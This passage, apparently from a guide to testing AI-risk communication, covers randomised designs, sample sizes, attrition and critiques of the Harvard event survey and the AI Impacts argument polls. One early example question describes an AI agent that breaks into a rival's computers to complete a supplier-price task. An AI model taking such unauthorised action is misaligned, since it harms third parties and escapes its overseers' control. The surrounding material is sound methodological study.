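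People who never saw the farmer can't answer questions about him, so both groups also need a new case to apply the idea to. For the weapon, it could be: "Soldiers set a weapon to attack any six-wheeled vehicle near a bridge. A six-wheeled bus arrives. What will the weapon do?" For loss of control, it could be: "A company asks an AI agent to find the cheapest supplier. The agent breaks into a rival's computers to read its prices, though nobody told it to. What is the most likely reason?" The correct answer is that the agent was trying to complete its task. With about 390 people in each group, a tester would have a good chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 60%.

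Asking people whether they agree with a claim doesn't test whether they understand the argument for it. Hou and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Someone who imagines a robot guarding its plug would agree, while a sceptic who understands the argument might not.

Hou and colleagues excluded participants who answered fewer than seven of nine questions correctly on a reading test. Of the 200 people who read about language models in human-like terms, 25 failed, compared with 38 of the 200 who read the plainer version. That gap could be due to chance, but removing people because of how they responded to a text can make the groups differ in ways that random assignment was meant to prevent. People who misunderstand an explanation are also part of the result when the purpose is to test it. A tester who wants to exclude careless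 participants should check their attention before showing them any of the material.

### Returning weeks later

A film's effect may be gone within a week, so the tester should ask the same people the same questions again a few weeks later. In the conspiracy experiment, belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. But those participants had argued with a chatbot about their own reasons, and the effect of a film that is the same for everyone may not last as long.

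Viewers who knew at the time that a scene of a blacked-out city was imaginary may later remember it as news. The tester can also check for this in a follow-up by asking them which of several events have really happened.

Some people won't come back. If a quarter drop out, the tester has to start with 524 people per group to finish with 393. If more people drop out of one group than the other, the remaining groups may no longer be alike.

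### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the March 2026 Harvard survey that the first section used to show the weakness of before-and-after surveys. Unusually, Nate Soares and Greg Kestin, who wrote the paper, also took part in the event. Soares, who had co-written the book the event was about, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin chaired the discussion, and for the next 35 minutes he questioned Soares and raised counterarguments.

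People chose from seven ranges of probability, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. The median answer rose by 20 points because it moved from one range to the next. The mean, a better guide to the size of the change, rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

Newcomers' estimates changed most, with the mean rising by 12 points among the 15 people who had known a little about the subject and by 3 among the 32 who had known a great deal. The mean fell among the ten self-described experts because of just two people. Newcomers may have moved more because the arguments were new to them, or because people with no settled view move towards whoever is speaking, in which case a sceptic might have lowered their estimates by just as much. The survey also asked about prior knowledge only after the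 event, when someone impressed by Soares might have felt they had known very little.

About 180 people attended, and 129 of them answered the first survey. Forty of those didn't answer the second, perhaps because some left early or weren't interested. If none of the forty changed their minds, the mean rise among all 129 would be about 4 points. Those who did answer the second survey had just listened to a speaker who was still in the room, so they may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous.

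The organisers could have created a comparison group for free by asking a randomly chosen half of the audience for their estimates at the door and the other half at the end. But with 90 people in each half, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. Everyone in the sample would also still have chosen to hear a talk about extinction. Because the organisers recorded the event, a researcher could now randomly assign strangers to watch the recording, a sceptic's talk or a lecture on something else.

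### The AI Impacts polls

Katja Grace and Nathan Young polled about 570 Americans in 2024 on written arguments for AI risk. They call the polls "small and scrappy" in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity "to go extinct or be substantially disempowered", read one of eleven arguments, and then gave a new estimate.

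In the main poll of 500 people, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points. About 20% of people raised theirs, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time.

The first, much smaller poll had gone the other way, with 21 people lowering their estimates, 7 raising them and 12 not changing them. Grace and Young think this happened because the first poll listed counterarguments under each argument, which they removed for the main poll. For example, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which contains the arguments they tested, answers a warning about people gaining too much power by saying that human values might be reasonably similar. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two versions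 went to different people in separate polls rather than to randomly assigned groups in one poll. Since counterarguments may have this effect, a film that will appear above a comment section needs a test in which some viewers also see a hostile reply.

Answers also depended on how people entered them. People who chose a range by pressing a button gave lower estimates than those who used a slider or a text box, possibly because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, perhaps because it is hard to select the same number twice. A campaign could make the public look more or less alarmed by changing the format. Differences between randomly assigned groups are more reliable than the estimates themselves, as long as every group uses the same format.

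Readers also found problems with the wording. The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that this argument put the experts' figure at around 5%. The average participant had started at 24% and would have had to lower that estimate to agree with the experts. Another reader could not tell what "substantially disempowered" meant.

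One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. As one reader suggested, they may have meant it was a good argument about music, but if so, their ratings of the other ten are also hard to interpret. The ranking is also mostly noise, with only about 45 people per argument.

### Common errors

View counts are an unreliable way to choose between two pictures, even though they are free to collect. People sometimes share a picture to make fun of it. Advertising platforms also tend to show each version to the users most likely to respond to it, so the two pictures may be shown to different kinds of people.

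Asking people what persuaded them is not much better, and MaxDiff has the same weakness. In Wilson's pilot, 100 people each read one of four texts about AI risk, and 79% said it had made them more concerned. This is weak evidence for Wilson's conclusion that public opinion is easy to influence, because the question was leading, 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, and there was no control group. A story about gradually losing control scored highest, but with 25 readers per text, the differences between texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

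Another error is to change several things at once, as Engagious did between its two rounds of dial tests. A charity that wants to test both a picture (a robot or a row of servers) and a remedy (present or absent) can make all four combinations and randomly assign about 200 people to each. It can then compare everyone who saw the robot with everyone who saw the servers, and everyone who saw the remedy with everyone who didn't. About 800 people in total are enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD for either the picture or the remedy. Detecting a 0.2 SD difference between the picture's effect with the remedy and its effect without it would take about four times as many.

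Campaigns often test material on their own mailing lists. The sympathisers on these lists have little room to become more worried, and their responses can't show whether the material annoys everyone else. If a film raises concern among supporters by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers it among opponents by the same amount, it will look successful in a mailing-list test.

Test results also go out of date. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed tests of 617 political advertisements with over 500,000 respondents. Features that made advertisements more effective in the 2018 elections did not make them more effective in 2020. A picture that worked before the break-in at Hugging Face may need retesting now.

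The last error is to report an increase in worry as an increase in understanding. Suppose a film raises viewers' worry about autonomous weapons from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale, while the share who know what chooses the target stays at 40%. The campaign would be wrong to announce that its film "helps the public understand killer drones". It could accurately announce that the film made viewers more worried about these weapons but no better at explaining how they work.
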